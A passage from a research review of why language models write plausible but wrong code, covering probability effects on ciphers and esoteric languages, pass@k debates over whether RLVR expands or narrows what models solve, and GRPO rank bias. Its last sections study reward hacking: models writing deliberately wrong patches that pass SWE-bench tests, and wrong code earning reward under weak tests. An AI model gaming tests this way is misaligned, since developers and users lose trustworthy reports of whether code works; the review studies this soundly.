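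On the shift cipher, o1 decoded 47% of the least probable sentences and 92% of the most probable ones, compared with 13% and 51% for GPT-4. o1 therefore did nearly as well on the least probable sentences as GPT-4 had on the most probable. But the gap in accuracy between the most and least probable sentences grew from 38 percentage points for GPT-4 to 45 for o1. The odds of a right answer were about 7 times higher on the most probable sentences than on the least probable for GPT-4, and about 13 times higher for o1. At least on this task, accuracy improved at both ends without becoming less dependent on probability.

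On five pairs of tasks, o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions. For acronyms, it got 100% when joining first letters and 99.9% when joining second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%. But scores this high leave little room for a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When o1 sorted words that all began with i, it did substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse order. On ciphers, it scored about the same with shifts of 13 and 12 when the hidden sentence was likely, but better with the more common shift of 13 when the sentence was unlikely, as the Bayes argument predicts.

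The length of o1's hidden reasoning gives a second measure. OpenAI did not show users the reasoning but did report how many tokens it took. The model used more tokens for improbable answers on all four tasks in that group. It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the acronym and cipher tasks than on the common ones, although accuracy was nearly identical. On the other three pairs, the token counts hardly differed. A user who looked only at accuracy would therefore miss the extra tokens o1 needed for the rare version of the acronym task.

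McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the effect could arise. Writing the reasoning is itself text generation, so it may drift towards likely text. A model may also favour a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible-looking answer. A trial in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) fits the second suggestion. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, decoded a cipher correctly, but only after long reasoning in which it repeatedly objected that the result "does not make sense in English". Asked to encode a text with a shift of 3, it followed correct steps but wrote down a wrong result. These are individual trials, so they are little evidence of how often either thing happens. A similar plausibility check on code would count against any correct solution that looks odd.

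There is little later evidence on ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method that automatically writes instructions for a task. These may include reminders, such as what to do at the end of the alphabet. The instructions helped most on uncommon shifts. They also helped some of the weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at its low setting, so those models had not mastered the task on their own. They lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. The gains suggest that some failures on uncommon shifts happen because the model doesn't spell out the procedure, which a reasoning model can learn to do for itself.

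### Familiar symbols with new meanings

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models a small C-like language and a complete set of formal rules for how it runs. The models had to predict, among other things, the final values of a program's variables. In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracts and `5 + 2` equals 3. In another, symbols from an ancient Caucasian script replaced the operators and keywords, and the models could learn their meanings only from the rules.

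With the normal rules, the best accuracy reached 90%. It dropped by as much as 40 to 60 points with altered meanings and more complex programs. Part of that drop is due to complexity alone, because the hand-written programs had a median length of 19 lines and the randomly generated ones nearly 800. Of the two altered conditions, exchanging operators is closer to what happens when a model writes plausible but wrong code, because an operator's familiar meaning then conflicts with the stated one. An unknown symbol only removes a familiar cue.

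In a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) used a simpler task to test whether the earlier one had just been too long. They asked open models only whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. The models still did especially badly when the rules changed the operators or replaced them with unknown symbols, which suggests that long calculations don't fully explain the earlier result. Accuracy also fell as the programs became more complex.

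The simpler task only partly tests the conflict between old and new meanings. The faulty programs contained five kinds of error, and three (a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop and an undeclared variable) do not depend on the exchanged operators. A model that ignored the new rules could often still recognise these errors. Only division really tests the conflict, because when `*` and `/` trade places, `x * 0` causes an error and `x / 0` does not.

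Both studies test models on reading code. Writing it may be different, because a model can sometimes avoid using a confusing construct that it would have to deal with as a reader.

### Rare programming languages

Another approach keeps the problem the same and changes the language of the solution. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) used 80 ordinary exercises, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. The researchers then asked five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for solutions in esoteric languages, which people invent mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands that work with a tape of memory cells. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count.

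The prompt included documentation for each language. Even so, the best result was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 with up to five rounds of interpreter feedback. No model solved any problem in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average.

Rarity surely lowers these scores, but the comparison with Python cannot show by how much, because the languages are also awkward by design, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge. A person who knew Brainfuck well would still take far longer to sort a list in it than in Python. The scores also do not follow rarity very closely. GitHub has 2,028 repositories tagged as Brainfuck and 86 tagged as Befunge-98, but GPT-5.4's best score in Brainfuck, 6.2%, was lower than its best in Befunge-98. It solved a few problems in Shakespeare, which has 11 repositories, and none in Whitespace, which has 125.

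Within months, models did much better when given tools. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six coding agents on the same exercises in four of the languages. The agents could edit files and run programs locally as often as they liked, and had three attempts at the hidden tests for each problem. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, and both solved every problem in Whitespace.

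The two agents often managed this without writing the unfamiliar language themselves. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they wrote Python programs that generated the code. In one case, Opus 4.6 first submitted a hand-written Brainfuck program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed all the tests. In Python, the agent could name a memory cell and reuse it instead of keeping track of every position, as it had to in Brainfuck.

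To see how much this detour mattered, Sharma and colleagues banned it. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29, out of 80. JavaScript worked almost as well as Python for the generators, so what the agents needed was a familiar general-purpose language. The 29 problems that GPT-5.4 still solved are far more than the five it had managed in the earlier study, which suggests that running and fixing code helped even without a generator. (The two studies differ in other ways too, such as the number of attempts.)

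Weaker agents gained much less from the same freedom, with Claude Haiku 4.5 averaging 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. A written description of the generator strategy did little for the three weaker agents that received it, but a library of working helper code raised the number of Brainfuck problems Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved from 12 to 64. The six agents' scores were 88 points apart on the esoteric languages but within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from popular Python projects. High scores in familiar settings are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will handle a company's private configuration language.

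An unfamiliar language had almost no effect on the strongest agents' final scores, although the effect was still large when they had to write the language directly. They got around the problem by writing likely text instead and having a computer convert it into the unfamiliar language. They also relied on errors that appeared when they ran the code. A function like `average_rating` produces no such error on any product that has ratings, so an agent finds the fault only if it thinks to try an empty list.

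### What could cause the gaps

In all of these experiments, the prompt contains the unusual rule, whether that is the swapped names, the size of the shift or the manual for the language. But requests for code often do not mention edge cases, so the model has to identify the requirement as well as write code that meets it. A model that reverts to familiar text despite explicit instructions could well do so more often when the requirement is unstated, but these tests do not measure that.

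These tests also estimate probability without access to the models' training data. Because OpenAI does not publish that data, McCoy and colleagues used GPT-2 to estimate how likely sentences were and a public collection of web text to count how often tasks appeared. These estimates do not always match the model's performance. In that collection, 13 is by far the most common shift for a shift cipher, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. Counts of GitHub repositories are an even cruder way to estimate how common programming languages are in the training data.

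A more serious problem is that models have usually had more of every kind of training on common tasks. Developers have good reason to include Python in RLVR and almost none to include Befunge-98. Poor results in Befunge-98 could therefore reflect too few examples in pre-training, too little RLVR, or both. Only the shortage of examples would be a problem from pre-training that RLVR had failed to fix. If the cause was too little RLVR, the method may have worked well wherever developers applied it.

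The improvement from GPT-4 to o1 is equally hard to attribute. The two models differ in their data and training, and OpenAI has disclosed little about either. Also, o1 always reasons before answering, while McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer without step-by-step work. A different prompt might have given GPT-4 some of o1's advantage. In the tests of reasoning models, accuracy still depended on probability after training. None of these tests included a matched base model, so they don't show whether RLVR reduced that dependence, increased it or left it unchanged.

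## Does reinforcement learning raise unlikely correct answers?

Sampling from one model before and after RLVR avoids comparing models that learned from different data. Most such experiments count correct answers, not errors. They test whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that the base model could not, or only makes it more reliable on problems the base model already solved occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. For plausible code, the difference matters most where the correct version is rare. If a base model includes the check for an empty list in one of every thousand attempts at `average_rating`, a user who asks once almost certainly won't get it unless training makes it common.

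### How a base model can overtake its trained successor

The dispute is mostly about pass@k at large k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

```
pass@k  =  1 − (1 − p)^k
```

A problem that the model solves on 1% of attempts has a pass@16 of about 15% and a pass@256 of about 92%. With enough attempts, a problem the model rarely solves therefore adds almost as much to the average pass@k as one it often solves.

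Suppose a benchmark has ten problems. The base model solves each of the first six in 20% of attempts, solves each of the next three in 1% of attempts, and never solves the last. After RLVR, it solves each of the first six in 80% of attempts and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 48% |
| 8 | 52% | 60% |
| 16 | 63% | 60% |
| 256 | 88% | 60% |

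The trained model is four times as likely as the base model to answer correctly on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it somewhere between 8 and 16 attempts.

Scores at the largest k are also noisy. Researchers often draw only as many samples as the largest k they report, so at k = 256 a single success marks a problem as solved. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 256 on a problem would be credited with solving it only 63% of the time, and two identical models would get different results on it in nearly half of all comparisons. Chance alone should produce about as many newly solved problems as newly failed ones, so the difference between the two counts is more informative than either count.

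### Correct answers lost and gained

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models overtook their trained versions on mathematics, code and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
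|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in single attempts came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. Stopping early would have kept nearly all of the gain with little of the loss. In a comparison of six RLVR algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the same test problems, so RLVR doesn't always cause this loss.

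Drawing 32 attempts per training problem instead of 8 raised pass@128, as one would expect if GRPO can reward a rare solution only when it appears in a group, although the run with 32 attempts was also shorter. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the ideal solution to the penalized objective, which preserves the relative odds of equally rewarded answers.

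For code, Yue and colleagues compared an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Code-R1, a version that other researchers had trained further on about 12,000 programming problems. They used HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming contest problems. They also tested DeepCoder-14B on LiveCodeBench. They report the same pattern as in mathematics, in which the trained models lead at small k and the base models catch up or overtake them as k grows. They list which problems each model solved for only one small block of LiveCodeBench, where the base model solved 23 and Code-R1 solved 20. Code-R1 lost four problems and gained one, which is too few to rule out chance.

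In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted gains and losses on a much larger scale. They drew up to 2,048 samples per programming problem from each model and sorted the problems by which model solved them. They mainly studied ProRL-1.5B, a small model trained with RLVR for an unusually long time, but also tested two 7-billion-parameter models, AceReason and Skywork-OR1.

| Trained model | Benchmark | Base solved | Trained solved | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
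|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | LiveCodeBench v5 | 46.4% | 43.0% | 129 | 10 | 21 |
| ProRL-1.5B | LiveCodeBench v6 | 43.5% | 42.0% | 54 | 1 | 3 |
| ProRL-1.5B | LiveBench coding | 62.5% | 56.2% | 67 | 5 | 13 |
| AceReason-7B | LiveCodeBench v5 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 197 | 5 | 6 |
| AceReason-7B | LiveCodeBench v6 | 64.1% | 63.4% | 82 | 1 | 2 |
| AceReason-7B | LiveBench coding | 85.9% | 85.9% | 109 | 1 | 1 |
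| Skywork-OR1-7B | LiveCodeBench v5 | 62.8% | 62.2% | 196 | 5 | 7 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | LiveCodeBench v6 | 64.1% | 62.6% | 80 | 2 | 4 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | LiveBench coding | 85.9% | 85.2% | 109 | 0 | 1 |

Gains do not exceed losses in any of the nine rows, and the largest group in every row, by far, is the problems that both models being compared solved. ProRL-1.5B gained 16 programming problems and lost 37, a gap that chance would seldom produce. The two larger models together gained 14 and lost 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The code results therefore give reasonable support to the claim that RLVR narrows what a model can solve for the smallest model, and weak support for the other two. They show no sign of a substantial expansion.

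Across all the benchmarks in *The Invisible Leash*, most of them outside programming, ProRL-1.5B kept 2,400 of its base model's correct answers, lost 163 and gained 36. The 2025 paper that introduced ProRL claimed in its title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries", and four of its authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash*. Part of the disagreement concerns Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles that ProRL was trained on. The base model often failed to put its answers in the required format, so Wu and colleagues rewrote prompts and made the scoring more tolerant. They say these changes explain why their results differ from those reported by ProRL's developers.

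Even with the fairer scoring, a few puzzles, such as colouring graphs with 20 vertices, became solvable only after training. Wu and colleagues think the model already had the pieces of these solutions and RLVR taught it to combine them. Even if they are right, a user who needs the combined solution still benefits from the training.

They also ran a controlled comparison in mathematics only, training one copy of a model to imitate written solutions and another copy, on the same problems, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On the largest benchmark, with 256 attempts per problem, the imitating copy gained 49 problems and lost 25, while the DAPO copy gained 25 and lost 61. So the training method alone can cause a net loss. Yue and colleagues found that imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1 raised a model's pass@k across the whole range they tested, so the benchmarks left room for gains.

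### Rare proofs and a reliable checker

The proofs that He and colleagues used for training were in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. If GRPO neglects rare correct answers even on such proofs, a faulty verifier cannot be the reason.

The starting model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, could already prove many theorems. On 200 theorems kept out of training, ordinary GRPO considerably improved pass@1 through pass@16. With hundreds of attempts per theorem, though, the trained model did worse than the starting model.

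Suppose training raises the chance of a valid proof by a fifth. If the model already proves a theorem half the time, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, while pass@512 stays at practically 100%. If it proves a theorem once in 512 attempts, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Improving pass@512 therefore requires raising the probability of proofs that the model finds about once in 512 attempts.

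GRPO seldom made unlikely correct proofs more probable. He et al. took the first 800 training problems, ranked the sampled proofs by their probability under the starting model, and checked which valid proofs had become more probable by the end of training. The more probable a valid proof was at the start, the more often training raised its probability, and it almost never did so for the rarest ones. They call this rank bias and reproduced it in a toy task with 128 possible actions and a small network.

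Their first remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays slightly less for valid proofs that the model already finds likely. In a group of G attempts, the most probable has rank 0 and the ranks increase as the attempts get less probable. The reward is

```
valid proof:     1 − 0.25 · (G − rank) / G
invalid proof:   0
```

The most probable attempt thus receives a reward of 0.75 if it is valid, and the least probable receives almost 1. If these are the only two valid proofs in a group of 32, ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of about 3.9. With the unlikeliness reward, the common proof's advantage is about 3.3 and the rare one's is about 4.4. When nearly every attempt in a group is valid, the most probable proof can receive less than the group's average reward, and the update then makes it less likely although it is valid.

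The second remedy is to take more than one update step on each batch of attempts. The first step may push the likely proofs up to GRPO's limit on how much their probability can rise, so that the next step mainly affects proofs that have not reached it. Extra steps slow training, since each update step added about 70 seconds to the roughly 120 it took to generate and check a batch.

| Training | Theorems proved, out of 9,600 |
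|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two update steps | 8,008 |
| Three update steps | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two update steps | 8,065 |

The best variant gained 358 theorems over the starting model, more than twice the gain of 153 from ordinary GRPO. All four modified versions also used a KL penalty five times as strong as ordinary GRPO's. In a control run on the held-out theorems, the stronger penalty alone stopped the decline at large k but barely improved on the starting model, so it probably explains only a small part of the difference. The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2, a drawback for anyone who wants a single answer.

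A larger run with both remedies raised pass@128 on the held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained version of the prover reached 87.5%, also well above the starting model. RLVR can evidently improve success rates when a model gets many attempts, at least up to 128.

He et al. attribute rank bias to the optimiser rather than the GRPO objective. They infer this from the form of the loss and do not report an experiment with a different optimiser.

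Rank bias may also arise because rare answers turn up less often in the samples, as in the gradient argument from the three-program example. This cannot fully explain the bias, because He and colleagues examined proofs that did turn up. But common proofs probably resemble one another, so an update that rewards one may also make the others more likely, while an unusual proof gets little help beyond its own reward. If so, the frequency of a whole style of proof would matter more than the frequency of any one proof. Nobody has yet tested the two explanations against each other in this setting.

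Losing a rare valid proof reduces correctness only if the model writes no other valid proof of the same theorem, and the ranking does not show whether it does. The unlikeliness reward would also be risky with weak tests, because a rare program that passes them earns the bonus even if it is wrong.

### Reported gains in competitive programming

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that RLVR extends what a coding model can do. It compares AceReason-7B with the model it started from on six versions of LiveCodeBench, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained model did clearly better on most versions, even with many samples. Skywork-OR1 showed a similar gap over its starting model on version 6. With many samples, that gap remained only on medium and hard problems,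 because both models eventually solved the easy ones.

Wu and colleagues tested the same pair, AceReason-7B and its starting model, and found that the trained model had no advantage at 2,048 samples. On LiveCodeBench v5, the starting model solved one more problem. Perhaps the two models' curves meet between 1,024 and 2,048 samples, as they would if training had mostly made rare solutions more common. Differences in prompts, length limits or the choice of problems could also explain the conflicting results. An advantage that lasts for a thousand attempts still matters in practice, since few users would draw that many samples.

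The "base model" in these comparisons is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a model whose training included RLVR. DeepCoder, ProRL-1.5B and Skywork-OR1 also started from models in this family. So these experiments measure what further RLVR adds to a model that already imitates one trained with RLVR. They provide little evidence about what RLVR would do to a model that has only been pre-trained.

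In mathematics, Wen and colleagues accept that base models catch up on ordinary pass@k but argue that the measure is misleading. Many competition problems have whole-number answers, so a model with a thousand attempts may guess the right one or reach it through faulty reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought, the written reasoning behind it, are correct.

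They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained successor. A smaller model judged each piece of reasoning several times, and they reported separate results for accepting the reasoning if at least one judgement, a majority, or all were favourable. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition, the trained model outperformed the base model at every k up to 1,024. On two easier benchmarks the difference was small because the base model also reached correct solutions within a few attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

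How far this supports the claim of new ability depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand and agreed with them. But they count incomplete reasoning as incorrect, and Wu and colleagues measured average responses of about 1,400 tokens for this base model and 5,000 for the trained one. Some of the gap may therefore come from how much the models write down. Yue and colleagues, working with a smaller Qwen model, read the reasoning themselves. Among the hardest school mathematics problems it solved, the base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning on 24 of 25. The figures for AIME 2024 were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. Guessing therefore inflates the base model's score but does not explain all of its successes.

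A correct answer reached by faulty reasoning resembles a wrong program that passes its tests. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues report that after 180 training steps, a model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose throughout training, even though the reward was not based on the reasoning.

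They offer a theorem to explain the rise. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. If p is the current share of responses with sound reasoning and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group are

```
sound reasoning:     (1 − p) · (α − β) / σ
flawed reasoning:    − p · (α − β) / σ
```

The first is positive and the second negative, and Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO steadily increases the share of sound reasoning.

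That conclusion does not always follow. The three programs for `average_rating` are a counterexample if "sound reasoning" is replaced with "correct program" and "right answer" with "passes the weak tests". The correct program B always passes, so α is 1. Of the wrong programs, A passes and C fails, so β is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The condition holds, and the average advantage is positive for correct programs and negative for wrong ones, although A earns the same reward as B. But without a KL penalty, plain gradient ascent lowers B's probability from the first step, because A gains faster.

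The theorem is more convincing where flawed attempts rarely succeed, or where training on one problem carries over to others. Wen and colleagues warn that RLVR may reinforce faulty reasoning if it happens to reach right answers more often than sound reasoning does. Their measurements suggest that this usually did not happen in mathematics. They did not apply CoT-Pass@K to code, where they consider ordinary pass@k reliable because the tests run the program.

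### What changes from token to token

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for sharpening within the answers. They took RLVR-trained models' responses to AIME problems and compared the trained model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at every token.

The base and trained models gave tokens nearly the same probabilities at more than 98% of positions when training used SimpleRL, a fairly conservative recipe, and at more than 83% when it used DAPO, which allows larger changes. Where the probabilities clearly differed, the trained model's top token was still among the base model's three most likely tokens more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. The base model had given that token a probability below 1% at about 5% of these positions for DAPO and almost never for SimpleRL.

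To test whether these few tokens caused the improvement, Meng and colleagues generated responses with the base model but substituted the trained model's tokens where the two models' predictions differed sharply. They also did the reverse, substituting the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses.

| AIME 2024 | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
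| SimpleRL's choices in the base model's text | 38 | 8% | above 25% |
| Base model's choices in SimpleRL's text | 29 | 26% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO's choices in the base model's text | 280 | 8% | above 44% |
| Base model's choices in DAPO's text | 173 | 45% | below 8.5% |

Replacing a few dozen tokens was enough to add or remove SimpleRL's entire gain. DAPO's larger gain required replacing more tokens, but still only about 8% of the response in one direction and 10% in the other. The base model's replacement tokens mostly looked reasonable locally, but they made the reasoning go wrong.

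These experiments used mathematics, but code also has tokens that determine how the rest of the answer goes. In `average_rating`, the correct program first differs from the common one at a single token, where it begins an `if` instead of adding up the ratings. Training could fix the function by making that token more likely, provided the correct program earned a higher reward than the common one.

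The token counts do not establish that the base model could already write everything the trained model writes. If a solution needed one particular choice at 38 points and the base model gave each choice a probability of 30%, it would make all 38 choices about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Real problems usually allow many routes to a solution, so the true odds are much better. But small changes among familiar tokens can still turn an answer that nobody would ever see into a common one, so what is sharpening at the level of tokens may amount to a new ability from the user's point of view.

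### Sharpening without training

If RLVR mainly sharpens, sampling differently from the base model should provide some of the same benefit. Karan and Du (2025) try this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method resamples repeatedly to favour whole responses that have high probability under the base model, with no further training. They report results close to those of GRPO, and sometimes better, on tasks that include HumanEval.

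This differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model begins a program with a loop 60% of the time and then writes one of ten equally likely programs, each with an overall probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time, it begins with an `if` and always writes the same program. At a temperature of 0.25, the model picks the loop about 84% of the time, because the first choice depends only on the probabilities of the first tokens. Raising the probability of each whole program to the fourth power, which is the same amount of sharpening, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the program with the `if` a probability of more than 99%.

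Sharpening whole responses can recover a good answer that token-by-token sampling misses. But it uses no tests, so if the most likely program has a fault, sharpening makes that fault nearly certain, as a low temperature does. When this method succeeds on a benchmark, it means the most likely whole programs there are often correct. RLVR with good tests can also lower the probability of a likely program that is wrong.

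### What pass@k can show about wrong code

A high pass@k at large k means that the model usually produces a correct program, or at least an accepted one, within k attempts. A model that writes one correct program and 255 wrong ones has solved the problem under pass@256, whether the wrong programs crash at once or look flawless and fail only on rare input. Researchers have to examine the failures to find out whether plausible errors survive RLVR, and none of the pass@k comparisons above does this for code.

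Pass@k can also overstate the base model's lead, because tests sometimes accept wrong programs. Yue and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, trust pass@k for code because a random guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests, but a plausible wrong program is more likely to pass than a random guess. If a model never solves a problem correctly but 1% of its attempts are faulty programs that the tests accept, the problem counts as solved in 92% of runs of 256 samples. Over many attempts, flawed tests can therefore favour whichever model writes more varied programs.

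For someone who asks once and uses the answer, pass@1 matters most, if the tests are good. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the share of right answers on new mathematics problems rose from 10% to 28%, leaving 72% wrong. Such a user benefits from this improvement even if the base model could have found the same answers in 256 attempts. Sharpening towards correct programs is a partial cure for wrong code in the single answer a user sees.

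Losing rare solutions is a separate fault from writing plausible but wrong code. It matters to people who can sample many attempts and check them reliably, as in formal proof, and to developers who want further training to find better solutions. It can make a model fail on a hard problem that it used to solve occasionally, but a model that now writes only one of the ten correct versions of a function it used to write is no less correct. A model can also keep all its variety and still give most users a function that crashes on an empty list.

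## What happens when the reward tests accept wrong code

Weak tests were letting wrong code through in automatic program repair years before RLVR. Researchers built systems that try many small changes to faulty code and keep a change, or patch, if it passes the whole test suite. They called such a patch "plausible", and "correct" only if it fixed the bug. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from three of these systems and found that the great majority were wrong and that most simply deleted functionality. Deleting the code that crashes stops the crash, and the suite still passes unless a test needs the deleted part.

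The repair systems kept patches that passed the tests but were not trained on them. RLVR also uses tests to select programs, but it then trains the model to write more programs like them, so a gap in the tests could teach the model to keep writing wrong code.

### How often the tests accept a wrong patch

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tried to get wrong patches past the tests of SWE-bench Verified. For each of 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to pass the tests but change what the code does. If a patch failed, the model could try again using the error logs. The first version of the paper reported success on 28.5% of these tasks and on 25% of a small sample from R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks built from real repositories.

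The current version lowers the SWE-bench figure to 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. It excludes three of the 14 flagged tasks, where the supposedly wrong patch had passed only because it contained the project's own fix. If a patch counts as wrong only when it differs from the official fix on an input that the bug report mentions, the figure falls to 8.2%. The figure rises with a stronger attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which also saw 30 lines of the official fix, got wrong patches accepted on 28 tasks in one run. A test suite's leak rate therefore depends on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. The 49 tasks also come from only two projects, Django and Astropy, and the R2E-Gym sample has at most 4 vulnerable tasks out of 16.

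Rajan also drops earlier evidence that, across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, models scored about 14 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks than on others of similar difficulty. Randomly chosen tasks produce a gap that large 8% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 7.6 points without the three mistaken flags.

For training, how often ordinary attempts earn a reward for wrong code matters more than what a deliberate attack can get past the tests. Rajan confirmed 324 rewarded but wrong patches among 5,016 attempts in SWE-smith, a public set of recorded attempts that developers use as training data. In a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the count was 9 out of 384. One of the nine was supposed to fix a random sampling routine, but the routine still returned the first items unshuffled on the bug report's own example. Two others came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated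 work in the same update, so a patch could ignore the bug report and still earn the full reward. Language models made all of these judgements, and no person labelled the cases. The counts are probably too low, since each patch got only a few probes.

Near misses may get through more easily than deliberate fakes. *Veritas* (2026) took the official fixes for DeepSWE, another set of repository tasks, and removed one block of changes at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, an incomplete fix still got full marks. When Rajan attacked version 1.1 of the same benchmark with one attempt per task and setting, wrong patches passed on 9 of 112 tasks. The benchmark versions and counting rules differ, so the rates are not directly comparable. But incomplete fixes resemble a model's genuine attempts at a task much more than deliberate fakes do.

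### Training the same model on weak and strong tests

None of these audits shows what a model learns from weak tests. The first version of Rajan's paper described an experiment that would, comparing training on flawed tasks with training on repaired ones, using the same amount of computation for each. Zhang ran a version of this experiment on MBPP.

The two arms of the experiment used the same random seeds and differed only in which tests determined the reward. The weak-test arm used the original MBPP tests, and the strong-test arm used only the extra tests from an extension called MBPP+. For most tasks the two sets share no inputs, so a program could pass all the extra tests and still fail an original one. This happened in 1.4% of the rewarded attempts in the strong-test arm.

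Zhang used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps with each of five seeds, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B. Zhang fixed the main comparisons and the rules for judging them before collecting the data.

The Qwen models then attempted 292 tasks they had not trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, and were graded with the extra tests. The strong-test arm scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the result is well within that limit.

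That limit is large for such a short experiment, however, because training improved the pass rate by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval, or about two points overall. A true gap of 0.74 points would mean that the weak tests had reduced the model's gain by roughly a third. The data are also compatible with no reduction.

The weak tests had a much clearer effect on the training reward. The weak-test arm earned 8.37 points more than the strong-test arm but was no better on new tasks. A developer who watched only the training reward would have overestimated the model.

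### What the weak tests paid for

Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the base model and ran both sets of tests on them. Of the 250 tasks, 77 leaked, meaning that at least one program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts on those tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The ranking of tasks by leakiness before training closely matched their ranking by false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match).

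The study reports several percentages for the Qwen model that are easy to confuse, because each is a share of something different:

| Share | Of what |
|---|---|
| 45.9% false positives | Rewarded attempts on the 77 leaky tasks |
| 2.1% false positives | Rewarded attempts on the other 173 tasks |
| About 15% false positives | All rewarded attempts under weak tests |
| 8.8% false positives | All attempts under weak tests, rewarded or not |
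| 47.57% truly wrong | The 2,821 false positives |

(The paper once describes the 8.8% as a share of rewarded attempts, but its counts only fit a share of all attempts.)

The last row matters because the first four count every program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones, and some of those programs are correct. One MBPP task asks for the length of the longest run of uppercase letters in a text. The expected answers in MBPP+ come from a reference solution with a bug, so the expected answer for "Aaa" is 0 instead of 1. Of the task's 102 extra tests, 48 have this kind of fault. In another task, the extra tests pass decimal numbers to a function that should only receive whole numbers. Elsewhere, a correct program fails because it is too slow for very large inputs.

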